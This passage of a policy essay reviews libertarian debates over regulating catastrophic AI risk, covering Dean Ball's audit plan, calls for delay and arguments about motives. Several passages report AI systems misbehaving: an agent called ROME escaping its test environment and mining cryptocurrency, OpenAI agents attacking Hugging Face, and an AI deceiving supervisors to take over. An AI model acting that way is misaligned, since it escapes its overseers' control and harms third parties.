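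Someone also has to pay for the defences. A shop that cleans its air protects people who never go there, so its owner has too little reason to buy the equipment. Buterin helped to design quadratic funding, a way of sharing out money for such projects. Each project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. If a hundred people give $1 each, the project receives $10,000, whereas a single gift of $100 brings in $100. The public chooses the projects by donating, and a central fund pays the difference between the donations and the total. Fees from AI developers' compulsory insurance could supply that fund. An obvious weakness is that one person can pose as many donors to increase a project's funding.

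Decentralised defence is most promising against human attackers whose abilities are not far beyond their victims'. It could prevent many cyberattacks and contain some engineered epidemics. Spreading defensive tools also makes it harder for a government or company with advanced AI to dominate everyone else, which is the danger that worries libertarians most. Decentralised defence is less useful when an attacker needs to succeed only once, as with a virus that spreads silently for months before it kills.

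Decentralised defence would probably fail against a superintelligence that arrived suddenly, since defences designed against familiar attacks might not stop one that nobody had imagined. Buterin seems to recognise this. In 2025 he wrote that if liability proved too weak, he would favour a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two, to buy time. Defenders could use their own AI, but they would have to trust it. If most of them relied on copies of a few models, a fault in the attacking AI might well be present in the defending ones too.

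## The case for a limited state role

Some libertarians want the state to act on catastrophic risk without waiting to see whether lawsuits and better defences are enough. They still distrust governments and expect officials to handle AI as slowly and clumsily as they handle everything else. A few of them support a state role because of that slowness.

### Buying time

Regulation makes it more expensive to run a business or do research, so it usually slows technological progress. Libertarians who judge policies by their results normally count this among regulation's worst effects. But delay is a benefit if the technology is likely to kill everyone within a decade or two. The libertarian who made this argument in 2023 is skeptical of governments, and also published the example in which regulation cuts the chance of a good future from 10% to 5%.

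People who hold this view want to give researchers more time to solve alignment. They don't expect official tests to catch a misaligned superintelligence, or officials to work out what values it should have. Yudkowsky, who has libertarian sympathies, asks for a worldwide moratorium on training runs above a certain size. During the moratorium, a crash programme would try to raise human intelligence so that people could solve alignment before somebody built a misaligned superintelligence by accident. Soares's proposed shutdown, which he considers a last resort, has much the same purpose.

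These libertarians support a limited state role even though they agree that governments spoil whatever they get involved in. They think governments do this in predictable ways, mostly by making things slower and more expensive, which is what they want to happen to AI. Their argument depends on consequences, so it won't persuade libertarians who argue from rights.

Someone who expects almost certain doom can support regulation even while believing that it usually makes things worse. Suppose the chance of survival is 2% without regulation, and regulation lowers it to zero nine times out of ten but raises it to 30% one time in ten. The average chance with regulation is 3%, so regulation is still worth trying. An optimist who starts from a 90% chance of survival should reject regulation if it lowers that chance to 80% nine times out of ten and raises it to 99% otherwise, because the average falls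 to about 82%.

But the pessimist may be wrong. If catastrophe is nearly certain, a law changes little, whether it is good or bad, so much of its expected effect depends on what it does if the pessimist has misjudged the danger. In the example, regulation raises the chance of survival by one percentage point if the pessimist is right and lowers it by about eight if the optimist is right. The pessimist should therefore support it only if he is at least 89% sure of his own view. Forecasters disagree so widely that few people should be that sure. A mild law, which is very unlikely to lower the chance of survival by eight points, requires much less confidence.

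An opponent of regulation can also argue that it would leave researchers less time or make their work harder. The libertarian who made the case for delay accepts that this would be a real objection, but thinks warnings about tyranny, centralised power or China usually miss the point. A dictator who wants to rule through a superintelligence needs an aligned one, and the pessimist doubts anybody will have one. This reply seems right about tyranny, but it seems to dismiss the concern about China too quickly, because a law that only moved research to a less careful country would give researchers no extra time. One reader also said that centralisation would be the main danger if AI soon became as clever as Einstein and then stopped improving, because people would then have most to fear from whoever controlled it.

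Another reader objected that the goal should be more good safety research before the danger arrives, rather than more time. This reader would rather have 10 million researchers for 30 years than ten researchers for 3,000. They argued that stopping chip production for a year in 2003 would have delayed AI by about a year but added almost nothing to safety research, because there was so little to study. They thought the same was probably true of 2013 and even 2018, but expected delay to become more useful as AI advanced.

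On this view, a government that wants a delay should delay the release of finished models, which researchers can study in the meantime, rather than the training of new ones. This advice has held up less well than the rest of the argument, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, which a rule about releases would not have prevented.

Libertarians who support AI regulation tend to be more pessimistic about AI than other supporters are. One reader suggested that this is a selection effect, since mild worry is enough to win over people who already like regulation, but only severe worry persuades a libertarian. The pessimism of these libertarians is therefore not evidence that libertarians in general fear AI more than other people do.

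### Dean Ball's route to regulation

Dean Ball supports some regulation even though he doesn't expect AI to kill everyone. In early 2024, soon after starting his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, he wrote that he didn't lose sleep over the idea. His main reason, drawn from Hayek, was that a superintelligence would lack the same information everyone else lacks. A program can master Go because the whole board is visible and the rules never change, but nobody can see the whole world. Ball also expected customers to reject unreliable AI, and pointed out that people could destroy a data centre if they had to.

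Ball thought language models could not make detailed plans and carry them out, but today's agents do. Even at his most sceptical, he wanted the federal government to know where the largest AI data centres were, who worked there and roughly what they were doing. He opposed giving governments a "kill switch" for AI, partly because somebody could hack it.

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposed that private bodies, authorised and overseen by the government, certify the developers of the most advanced ("frontier") systems. Developers that chose to take part would receive protection from lawsuits over what their customers did with the models.

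Ball then spent about five months in the White House as the main staff drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, according to his *Biography*. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* (2026), he says he wrote the plan both for official Washington in July 2025 and for the same people a little later, once they had begun to take advanced AI more seriously. He also says that he warned about catastrophic risk inside the administration and regrets not opposing more forcefully the advisers who played it down.

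In December 2025 he told Robert Wiblin of the careers charity 80,000 Hours that some form of superintelligence would very likely arrive within twenty years. He considered the use of AI in bioweapon research a real threat, but still thought government in a democracy is "sort of meant to be reactive".

Five months later, on 4 May, Ball and Ben Buchanan, President Biden's AI adviser, complained in the New York Times that Washington lacked urgency (*A.I. Is a National Security Risk. We Aren't Doing Nearly Enough*, 2026). They said that they came from different parties but agreed that AI posed "immediate risks to national security". According to AI Law Wiki (2026), they asked for tighter export controls on advanced chips and mandatory safety audits of the most advanced models.

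This was less of a reversal than it looked. Ball had said that governments should react to dangers, and by then new models could help criminals mount devastating cyberattacks on hospitals, banks and power plants.

### Four reasons and a short list of rules

Ball defended himself in *Before Leviathan Wakes* (2026), where he says he is torn between libertarianism and conservatism and calls the state "a kind of tragic necessity". He opposes "literally almost all AI regulation" but makes an exception for catastrophic risks, by which he means extreme damage from people misusing AI. He does not include an AI that turns on humanity by itself.

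Ball gives four reasons for the exception. First, mass death is bad. Second, defending people against it is one of the main purposes of the state. Third, companies could not pay for losses on that scale, so the market gives them too little reason to prevent such losses. Fourth, Ball is certain that the national security agencies will intervene once they understand what the models can do. He fears that they will try to keep the best AI for themselves, which would give the state a new instrument of tyranny and deprive everyone else of the benefits, so he wants the law to define their role before they intervene.

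Ball adopts Tyler Cowen's principle of "sustainable methods of perpetual interference", meaning rules that improve safety somewhat and give governments some control but not too much. One of Ball's readers complained that this was too vague to mean anything. Ball's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published a few weeks later, is much more specific.

California, New York and Illinois already require leading developers to publish a safety framework that sets out how they will manage dangerous abilities in their models. Ball would make this a federal requirement and have outside auditors check whether each company follows its framework and how it supervises the use of AI to build better AI. The auditors would be private, because the work requires highly paid experts and large amounts of computing power at short notice, and because foreign governments might trust them more than an American agency.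 A federal agency or council would license the auditors. There might be one for cyberattacks, another for biological weapons and a third for self-improving AI.

Ball leaves open whether the government would require certification or encourage it by offering certified companies contracts or protection from lawsuits. He expects strong pressure to get certified either way, since a company without a certificate would have trouble finding insurance or large corporate customers. The Great American AI Act, a draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, is very close to his plan. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, dates the draft to the same week of June as OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law.

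He would apply the rules to companies instead of individual models, as *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan 2025) had already recommended. A company produces many models, and it may soon update them every day or keep a different version for each customer. It also uses its best models internally before the public sees them. And because of the falling costs that worry Hanson, any legal threshold based on training compute quickly goes out of date.

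Falling costs also weaken Ball's own proposal, because companies too small for his rules to cover will soon have the same dangerous abilities. His plan would therefore give the country some warning of each new danger but could not contain it for long. This is close to Toner's idea of using the delay to prepare, and Ball does want the government to focus on repairing vulnerable software, screening orders for synthetic DNA and detecting new diseases.

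### What Ball rejects

Ball opposes new laws on discriminatory, addictive or price-setting algorithms, official rules against misinformation, and most regulation of how businesses and consumers use AI. He thinks existing law and ordinary trial and error will deal with these problems. He also opposes taxes and rules meant to protect jobs from AI, because he sees no job losses yet that would justify them. He would repeal whole areas of existing law to accommodate robots and self-driving cars.

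He also opposes pauses and bans, though he is more open to voluntary restraint. He told The Cognitive Revolution that he was intrigued by the idea of a letter from the Federal Trade Commission promising not to treat a narrow agreement to slow down as a cartel. He added that the agreement would need careful limits because companies might pass off anti-competitive behaviour as safety.

Ball also opposes having the government approve models itself. President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 that set up voluntary testing of new models, and Ball argued that this was in practice a licensing system whose requirements nobody knew, including the officials who ran it. He objects to the secrecy and official discretion as much as to the testing. Some of the tests are classified, so an agency could hold back an unannounced model for failing a standard the public could not read.

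Ball also dislikes letting judges and juries second-guess how companies design their algorithms. Gabriel Weil trusts juries to do this, although both men contributed to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which calls for rigorous outside assessment of the leading companies. Weil wants the threat of huge damages to force companies to look for better precautions. Ball's original plan would remove part of that threat, so it reduces the danger only if certifiers prevent misuse better than the lawsuits would have. Lawsuits do little anyway to prevent a disaster whose damages would far exceed what the company could pay. But companies would also gain valuable protection in the near misses that Weil wants to punish, while giving up very little in return.

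### Auditors who check a company against its own promises

Ball concedes the criticism that auditors under his plan would only check whether a company keeps promises it wrote for itself. A company that promises little would therefore be easy to certify. He answers that nobody yet knows how to write a good safety standard, that the leading companies are in the best position to try, and that there isn't much time. After a few years of working inside the companies, auditors might agree on best practice, and they or a government agency could then write a proper standard.

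This is a reasonable way to begin, but a strict standard might matter most in the early years. As a partial remedy, one reader proposed that auditors could ask for a record of what a company had given up, such as a performance improvement it rejected because of a safety concern. A company with a lax framework would have very little to record, though the reader admitted that a company could still stage some of these sacrifices.

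A public choice economist would worry more about who pays the auditors. Before the 2008 financial crisis, American regulators relied on private credit-rating agencies they had officially recognised. The banks selling mortgage securities paid for the ratings, and the agencies gave top ratings to securities that later collapsed. Ball's plan allows licensed auditors to compete, which could worsen this conflict of interest if companies were free to choose the most lenient.

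OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have expressed support for the general idea, and in June 2026 Ball announced that he was joining OpenAI to lead a new policy team. He insists that the proposal is his own. He published the first version more than a year before he announced the job, so he probably did not design it to please an employer. Large companies may still like it because they can afford the audits.

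### The charge of betrayal

The article with Buchanan angered many of Ball's former allies among the accelerationists. Geoff Shullenberger reports in Compact's *AI and the Crisis of 'Classical Liberalism'* (2026) that they denounced him on X as a turncoat, another "safetyist" who wanted to bring about Luddite totalitarianism. Ball replied that nobody needed theories about regulatory capture, or about his being a secret Democrat or effective altruist, to explain his opinions. The charge that he changed sides is weak, because he had been writing about private certification for over a year and had never agreed that the danger was imaginary.

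Shullenberger's own criticism is that leaving the AI industry alone could lead to the world government that classical liberals fear. Classical liberals usually ask governments to leave industry alone because competition makes everybody richer, while intervention leads towards tyranny. But some AI industry leaders predict that their product will create a permanent underclass. Many of them are also influenced by Nick Bostrom, who described a "singleton", a single agency that makes the decisions for the whole world. Shullenberger argues that if one company gets far enough ahead to create a singleton, the result will be that world government.

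He found a hint of this in Ball's own essay, which suggested that AI might one day perform enough of the state's core functions to make new kinds of civilisation possible. Ball was "intrigued" by this as a classical liberal but afraid of it as a conservative, because he distrusts plans to remake the world from above.

Ball answered that he does not think a singleton is likely. He compared AI to the Industrial Revolution, which remade the world in ways nobody could have predicted. Much of it was done "to people rather than by them", and though it turned out for the better, he thought a reasonable person at the time could have opposed it. Shullenberger called this "well put" and said he had not meant the article mainly as an attack on Ball.

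The comparison answers part of the criticism. Thousands of competing firms made the Industrial Revolution, and none of them could take over the world, so if no AI company gets far ahead of the others, leaving them alone is not a plan for world government. Ball has given a reason to expect that none will. A chipmaker will not let an AI share its secrets with rivals, so customers will pay to keep any one system from knowing everything. But this restraint depends on customers, who have no influence before an AI is released, and that is when Ball himself expects companies to make their most important decisions about self-improving AI.

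### Whether Ball underrates misalignment

Ball's exception covers only misuse, so much of his argument depends on whether he is right to set misalignment aside. When Congressman Beyer asked why he was sceptical, Ball replied that alignment research had progressed further than many specialists expected, and that intelligence is very useful for solving practical problems but not infinitely useful. He admitted one weakness in this view, that an AI might design a germ capable of wiping out humanity, though he supports strong defences against engineered diseases anyway.

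Elsewhere Ball has listed four obstacles to an AI that tried to take over the world. It would need capital, have to deal with systems too complex to predict, need knowledge that people keep hidden, and keep encountering human supervisors. *It's Time to Take Existential Risk from AI Seriously* (2026) answers each point.

To show how an AI might obtain capital, the essay cites ROME, an agent built by researchers affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba. In March 2026, ROME got out of its test environment during training and began mining cryptocurrency without being told to. The essay also argues that an AI would not have to predict a complex world perfectly, only manage it better than people do. Ball's example of hidden knowledge is the know-how inside TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, but in 2025 nine TSMC engineers took more than 1,000 photographs of the company's confidential diagrams.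 Finally, the essay argues that supervisors would have to realise they were dealing with a hostile AI, and people fall for much simpler deceptions.

But Ball argued that the four obstacles are formidable in combination. If an AI had an independent 50% chance of getting past each one, it would get past all four about 6% of the time. With a 90% chance at each, it would succeed about two-thirds of the time. The chances are probably not independent, since an AI clever enough to deceive its supervisors could also deceive people into giving it money and secrets. That makes the combination less reassuring than Ball suggests. On the other hand, ROME's developers discovered that it was mining cryptocurrency, and an AI would have to avoid discovery for much longer to take over the world.

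Ball expects companies to invest in alignment because an aligned model is a better product. His critic's best argument in the essay is that customers can see whether a model follows instructions and refuses to help with a bioweapon, but nobody can yet tell whether it would behave the same way if escaping control seemed possible. Companies will therefore invest more in restraining their models, which they can demonstrate, than in giving them the right goals, which they can't. Ball believes that people will cope by correcting mistakes as they find them, but this works only while the mistakes are small enough to correct.

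Ball's policy here is better than his argument for it. He justifies his exception by misuse, but auditors who examine how a company uses AI to build AI would also be looking where misalignment is most dangerous. Someone who disagrees with him about misalignment could support the same audits, and would probably want the auditors to have the power to stop the work.

### Frazier's trial rules

In a commentary for Cato, Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, calls for a method of governing rather than a particular rule. He expects the adjustment to AI to take a decade or more, and warns against policies that appeal to voters before the next election, such as a tax on robots. He also thinks ordinary regulation is too slow, because developers change their products and internal policies faster than any committee can follow.

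He would therefore have governments test policies in pilot programmes and measure the results. Laws would include an expiry date and a compulsory review. He would like to hear politicians say, "We tried this. It did not work." The law would protect people from unnecessary interference, even popular interference, in their freedom to think, speak, work, worship and raise their families.

Expiry dates and reviews respond directly to the ratchet effect, and Ball's proposal has no equivalent. The weakness of Frazier's method is that it relies on measured outcomes. This suits his own examples, such as schools, courts and the licensing of professions, because a school district that chooses a bad AI policy can change it the following year. But a pilot programme cannot test whether a policy prevents extinction, and a decade without a catastrophe would not show whether the rules had prevented one or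 were never needed. The method could still apply to smaller parts of the problem. For instance, Congress might require audits for three years and let the law lapse unless the auditors had found faults that the companies had missed.

### How far each would let the state go

| | What the state may require | Of whom | On what evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libertarians who want to buy time | Delay, up to a worldwide halt to large training runs | Anyone able to train a large model | A convincing argument that the likely result is extinction |
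| Ball | A published safety framework and outside audits, perhaps a certificate | The few largest developers | Models that could already help criminals cause a catastrophe |
| Frazier | Trial rules that expire unless reviewed and renewed | Government agencies as well as companies | Measured results |

The attack on Hugging Face shows how these positions would differ in practice. Libertarians who want to buy time would have stopped such models from being trained. Under Ball's rules, an auditor would check whether OpenAI had tested its agents as its framework promised. The auditor would check this even if OpenAI had never released the model, because the rules apply to the company. But if the framework had not covered agents that reach the internet, the auditor would have had no broken promise to report. Frazier's approach might lead to a temporary duty to report such attacks, followed by a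 review of whether the reports had helped prevent later ones.

The three proposals also require different amounts of trust in the state. Frazier's depends on officials admitting failure, which public choice theory gives little reason to expect, though an expiry date ends a bad law even if they don't. Ball's depends on an agency that can tell a good auditor from a bad one. The libertarians who want to buy time need very little competence from officials, but they need governments to be able to stop everyone, including one another.

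## Analogies, accusations of motive and burden-shifting in the debate

Most people encounter the argument about AI risk in short columns, podcasts and posts, which have little room to explain a proposal like Ball's or an estimate like Carlsmith's. Commentators often compare the warnings with an earlier scare or point out who profits from them. These arguments can be informative, but they usually support a narrower conclusion than audiences draw.

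### Failed prophecies

Marc Hyden opens the R Street Institute's *Is AI doomsday another bust?* (2026) by recalling that the Mayan calendar supposedly put the end of time in December 2012, and that the climate activist Greta Thunberg "seemed to forecast an apocalypse by 2023". Hyden implies that the AI apocalypse won't arrive either.

Both examples are weaker than they look. A long cycle of the Maya calendar ended in 2012, but there is no good evidence that the Maya expected the world to end with it. In 2018 Thunberg shared a warning that climate change would wipe out humanity unless people gave up fossil fuels within five years. The five years were the time left to act, and the warning did not say when humanity would die out. Better examples of failed prophecies, which Hyden could easily have found, would show that people readily believe the world is ending, so the belief alone is poor evidence.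 But they would not refute a forecast reached by a different method, such as an astronomer's prediction of an asteroid strike, even if a numerologist had reached the same conclusion.

Lists of past panics also tend to leave out the warnings that came true. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen praises one such list, the Pessimists Archive, in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), an influential essay against AI regulation. He does concede that a panic can form around a legitimate concern. Alan Jacobs, a humanities professor who annotated the essay, asked whether anyone had ever correctly predicted harm from a technology and, if so, where they were in the archive. The American doctor Alice Hamilton did so in 1925, when she warned that leaded petrol would poison the public. The last country to sell it for cars stopped only in 2021.

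Past failed predictions count for more against a forecast when the same person made them about the same subject. The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, gave a good example in its commentary on Coxon's resignation. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton predicted that AI would make radiologists obsolete within about five years, but there are now more of them than ever. Hinton has since explained that machines did become very good at reading scans, but hospitals did more scans because they became cheaper. He was roughly right about what the technology could do but wrong about its effect on the world, and a forecast of extinction depends on both.

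Sceptics can also check Coxon's forecast, quoted by Hyden, that "by the end of next year things could be out of control already". If nothing like that has happened by the end of 2027, people should trust his later forecasts less, even though he said only "could".

### Covid and climate

Two weeks after the resignation, the British magazine UnHerd published Michael Lind's *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic* (2026). Lind is not a libertarian, so the comparison is not limited to small-government advocates. David Strom's *Just Because the AI Doomerism Is Overhyped* (2026), on the conservative site Hot Air, more bluntly calls the warnings "the COVID playbook", arguing that terrified people will accept things they would normally refuse. The Daily Wire commentary calls them "reminiscent of the climate alarmism that used to be popular on the Left".

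The comparison is a fair warning that frightened legislators write hasty laws, as Bate also concluded from the pandemic, but it does not show that the danger is unreal. The World Health Organization estimates that the pandemic caused about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, so somebody who thinks lockdowns were a mistake should conclude that governments can respond badly to a real danger. Similarly, the planet warmed even though some activists exaggerated climate change.

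Lind argues mainly that existing law can deal with AI if legislators modify it where necessary. He is impressed that President Trump and Lina Khan, President Biden's antitrust chief, both said something similar in September. But Khan's post also called for pursuing new efforts "alongside enforcing existing laws", so she agrees with Trump less than Lind suggests. Lind adds that there is no "one" AI, only a tool with different uses in medicine, commerce or defence. That is a good reason to leave a medical chatbot to medical regulators, but it is less helpful for dealing with an agent that escapes from a laboratory before any industry has started using it.

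### Bootleggers and Baptists

The most sophisticated argument about motives comes from Bruce Yandle. In 1976 he joined a federal council that reviewed proposed regulations, expecting to teach regulators some economics. In his 1983 account, *Bootleggers and Baptists*, he wrote that many of them already knew quite a bit. He was more surprised that industry representatives sometimes feared he would get rid of costly rules. He concluded that companies often want regulation because it protects them from competition.

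Yandle took his name for the pattern from Sunday closing laws. Baptists supply a moral argument that politicians can repeat in public, and bootleggers quietly pay some of the political costs. He argues in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* that social regulation lasts when both kinds of group demand it. He adds that bootleggers care mainly about the details. They want the law to close the shops on Sunday but would never support a ban on Sunday drinking.

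Yandle's best example is the Clean Air Act of 1977, which made every new coal-fired power station install expensive scrubbers, even if it burned clean coal. Environmental groups celebrated, and so did producers of dirty coal in the eastern United States, who no longer had to fear competition from cleaner western coal. Yandle also describes the protection of the northern spotted owl in the 1990s. The timber company Weyerhaeuser had to restrict logging on 320,000 acres of its own land, but the rules also closed more than five million acres of federal forest to loggers. Lumber prices soared, and the company's quarterly earnings rose 81% in a year.

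Sulphur pollution was nevertheless damaging people's lungs, and the owl was under real threat. Yandle's theory explains why laws against real harms can be so wasteful. Because bootleggers will exploit true alarms as readily as false ones, the theory doesn't help anyone decide whether a harm is real.

Andreessen applied the "Bootleggers and Baptists" theory to AI in June 2023. His Baptists are people who sincerely believe that AI threatens humanity ("strap them to a polygraph, they really mean it"). His bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation shielded them from start-ups and open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify. He thinks the bootleggers usually win, and cites the banking reforms that followed the 2008 financial crisis. In his account, reformers wanted to deal with banks that were "too big to fail", but the banks helped shape the law and are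 now much larger.

Andreessen acknowledges that "it isn't sufficient to simply identify the actors and impugn their motives", and that Baptists can be right even when they serve as cover for bootleggers. He then argues on the merits that AI is mathematics and code and can no more want to kill people than a toaster can. OpenAI's agents have since shown that software can pursue a harmful course without being alive. Andreessen soon returns to motives, writing that professional safety researchers "are paid to be doomers".

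Andreessen's definition of a bootlegger stretches Yandle's theory too far. In Yandle's theory, a bootlegger profits from the rule itself, whereas a salaried researcher gets paid whether or not the rule passes. By Andreessen's definition, a doctor with a grant to study cancer is also a bootlegger. Jacobs followed one of the links Andreessen offered as evidence that people are paid to attack AI, and found a Stanford project that had reported on AI's benefits as well as its dangers.

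The same test implicates Andreessen, whose venture capital firm backed 18 AI start-ups in 2022 and at least ten more in 2023, according to figures quoted by TIME. In July 2023, while he was on Meta's board, he said on his firm's podcast that big companies wanted "a government-protected cartel". Confino (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the 'big companies'*, reports that a spokesperson would not say which companies he meant.

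Yandle's theory is more useful for judging a particular rule. He lists some signs that bootleggers have influenced a rule, such as requiring a particular technology instead of a result, or treating existing firms more leniently than new ones. A licence that today's AI companies received automatically would look very suspicious, while a rule requiring only the largest developers to report test results would look much less suspicious, since it would burden the supposed bootleggers and spare their smaller rivals. Yandle also observes that companies cannot build a cartel around the common law, because judges are unpredictable and sometimes shut polluters down. An AI company that asks for regulation along with protection from lawsuits therefore deserves more suspicion than one that accepts liability.

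In Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*, Yandle himself considers Sam Altman's 2023 request for an agency to license AI. He thinks it exposes Altman as a potential bootlegger, but says the moral appeal "may well be altruistic—who can know?" An R Street Institute review of regulatory capture notes that such alliances "need not be cynical". Both are more careful about judging motives than most people who use the theory.

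### Marketing and the "psyop"

A simpler charge is that AI companies talk about extinction to sell AI. According to the summary of Messer (2026), *The death of humanity*, a commentary in Fortune, "Everyone selling you that story is selling you something." The charge is just as popular on the socialist left. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour argues that insiders who warn of extinction are really saying that their own work is supremely important and needs enormous investment.

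Within three days of Coxon's resignation, some people were calling the controversy a "psyop", a term from military psychological operations. Elon Musk was one of them, shortly before he backed Amodei's call for a slowdown. Robby Soave replied on 11 September in the Reason article *AI Doom Is Misguided, Not a Psyop*, warning that "the pro-AI side must avoid succumbing to paranoia and bad faith". He thought there were less conspiratorial explanations for politicians and reporters repeating the warnings.

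Soave still allowed that the companies might be exaggerating. He wrote that Hubinger's estimate "still could be a marketing stunt!" and that it sounded more like a gimmick than sober analysis. He compared Anthropic with Meta, which has publicly supported social media regulation that critics thought would entrench its products. His position is consistent, because a person can suspect a company of dramatising its product without believing that somebody staged the entire controversy.

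The Daily Wire commentary was much more certain: "This was an op — there's no question about it." It pointed out that Coxon was 27, had been at Anthropic for five months at most, and posted from an account that had been almost dormant. Within fifteen minutes, officers of three groups that campaign on AI had shared his post. Each group or an affiliate had received grants from Jaan Tallinn, a co-creator of Skype and a major investor in Anthropic.

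Some of this is good evidence of planning. Coxon gave the Wall Street Journal an exclusive, so he obviously prepared his departure, although he told Fox News he had not coordinated it with any third party. But Tallinn was funding work on AI risk years before Anthropic existed, and people who run such groups would naturally share a post like Coxon's. The commentary also infers that Coxon joined Anthropic intending to quit, even though it had just quoted the Journal's simpler explanation that he moved there because of its reputation for safety. He may well have then been disappointed.

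Warnings can be true even if they are part of a fully coordinated campaign. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is seriously dangerous, and that a company would be 90% likely to issue a warning if the danger were real and 60% likely if it were not, because fear helps sales. After hearing the warning, the reader should raise the estimate to about 14%. If the company were equally likely to warn in both cases, the estimate should stay at 10%. It should fall only if companies are more likely to warn about harmless products than about dangerous ones, and the tobacco industry did the opposite. If the marketing charge is correct, a company's warning may therefore be worthless as evidence, but that is no reason to think AI is safe.

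Much of the evidence also comes from people with nothing to sell. Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power. He also found a record of Amodei debating the danger with Yudkowsky in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, even though refusing could have cost him $2 million. Such sacrifices are strong evidence that people believe what they say about the danger, though they could still be mistaken.

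Alexander makes the same move himself. He notes that, of the three scientists often called the godfathers of AI, the one who isn't worried runs a $3 billion AI company. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, also points to financial interests among those who dismiss the risk, arguing that industry insiders and political groups have promoted the psyop theory for their own reasons. He admits that well-funded groups promote the warnings too. Because both campaigns have money behind them, the funding doesn't show which one is right.

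### Sudden passion

Rikki Schlott, whose comment Cato published on 29 September, described herself as fairly libertarian and "suspicious of when everyone all of a sudden becomes very populist and passionate". This is a healthy instinct about evidence, because when millions of people change their minds over one post, most of them are copying each other. Coxon's post had more than 150 million views, according to the Daily Wire, but it contained little about AI that specialists had not known the week before.

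Distrust of sudden passion is a worse guide to the danger itself, because only the attention was sudden. MIRI had been giving much the same warning for two decades. The alarm also wasn't universal. By the Daily Wire's count, two governors, seven senators and thirteen representatives responded by calling for AI regulation, and only three of these 22 were Republicans. That gives Schlott some reason to suspect partisanship. But the backlash against the warnings was just as sudden, so anyone who distrusts sudden passion should distrust the backlash too.

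### Cults and creeds

Andreessen writes that concern about AI risk "has all the hallmarks of a millenarian apocalypse cult". He supports this by inserting AI, in square brackets, into an encyclopedia's definition of millenarianism, the belief in a coming transformation of society. Discourse Magazine wrote of Yudkowsky's "feverish prophecies" and compared him to the evangelist Billy Graham. These comparisons suggest that people hold such beliefs for social or spiritual reasons, so an outsider can ignore them.

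The comparison to religion is partly reasonable. Many safety researchers around San Francisco know each other and read the same few writers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached it independently. But they disagree publicly about the central question, with Hubinger's estimate starting at 10% and Kokotajlo's at about 80%. The charge would be stronger if the group expelled doubters or explained away every failed prediction. Resembling a religion proves little, because any warning of a great disaster that people could avoid by changing their ways will sound like a sermon.

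Techno-optimist writing can resemble religion too. Farrell (2023), in *The Religion of the Engineers; and Hayek Its True Prophet*, counted 113 uses of "we believe" in Andreessen's later *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* and called it the creed of a Religion of Progress. This resemblance has no bearing on whether technology causes growth.

The cult charge also conflicts with the marketing charge, because a cultist believes the claims too strongly while a cynical salesman doesn't believe them. A movement can contain both kinds of people, as Yandle's theory allows, but a critic who accuses the same person of both has probably not examined either charge closely.

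### The race with China

Hyden warns that if the Sanders bill stopped AI development in America, Chinese competitors would face no such obstacle and "would then easily surpass us". Andreessen calls Chinese dominance "the single greatest risk of AI". Both imply that America must not slow down, whatever the danger.

The strength of this argument depends on whether China would slow down too. Suppose each country's AI carries a 10% risk of killing everyone if developed at full speed and 5% if developed slowly. If both countries race at full speed, China has a 10% chance of finishing first, which would lead to a worldwide dictatorship if people survived. If America slowed down alone, China's chance would rise to 40%.

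| Policy | Extinction | Worldwide dictatorship |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 10% | 9% |
| America slows down alone | 7% | 36% |
| Both slow down | 5% | 9.5% |

With these invented numbers, a country that slows down on its own reduces the risk of extinction by three percentage points and raises the risk of dictatorship by 27, so doing so makes sense only for people who think extinction is at least nine times as bad as dictatorship. If both countries slow down, the risk of extinction falls by five points and the risk of dictatorship hardly changes. The race is therefore a strong objection to a one-sided pause but a weak one to a treaty, unless China would cheat.

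Hyden notes that China's top spy chief has warned that AI could threaten the Communist Party's hold on power, and jokes that the robots must therefore be capitalists. The warning makes a treaty a little more plausible, because a government that fears losing control of AI shares at least one interest with Americans who fear the same thing.

Andreessen says that nobody can contain AI because it is "like air", but also that America must win the race and make sure China does not. If the knowledge spreads that easily, no lead will last long. He also proposes following Ronald Reagan's Cold War strategy, which involved a very large increase in military spending and is hard to reconcile with small government.

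### From a bad remedy to an unreal danger

Andreessen mentions that some believers would accept airstrikes on data centres and even a risk of nuclear war. He says their position is so extreme, and "already calling for physical violence", that he will question their motives as well. He thus turns an objection to a remedy into a reason to doubt the people who describe the problem. President Trump made a similar move more briefly in remarks that Hyden quotes. He called the whole thing "a hoax", then contradicted this by saying that people had to be "a little careful", but "that doesn't mean we are going to stop an industry".

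A law's flaws are not evidence about what AI will do. A patient may reasonably refuse an operation that is more dangerous than the tumour, but refusing does not make the tumour less dangerous. One version of the inference is sound. If the warnings come mainly from people who already wanted control of the industry, listeners should discount them. Doing so removes some of the evidence for the danger but does not show that the danger is absent.

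Psychological experiments could test whether dislike of regulation causes disbelief in catastrophic AI risk, but the two positions are logically independent. Hyden leaves readers to decide whether Trump or the AI industry is telling the truth, and opposes the Sanders bill either way. Newport thinks superintelligence is a fairy tale but still wants intervention, because he finds the people who run the AI companies "far too weird" to act reasonably.

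Supporters of regulation make the opposite leap, from an estimate of the risk to a particular policy. The Daily Wire reproduces a post in which Representative Ro Khanna cites a 10% chance of extinction and immediately demands a federal agency, certification before release, compulsory insurance and criminal penalties. The estimate is a reason to look for ways to reduce the risk, but it does not show that a federal agency would reduce it.

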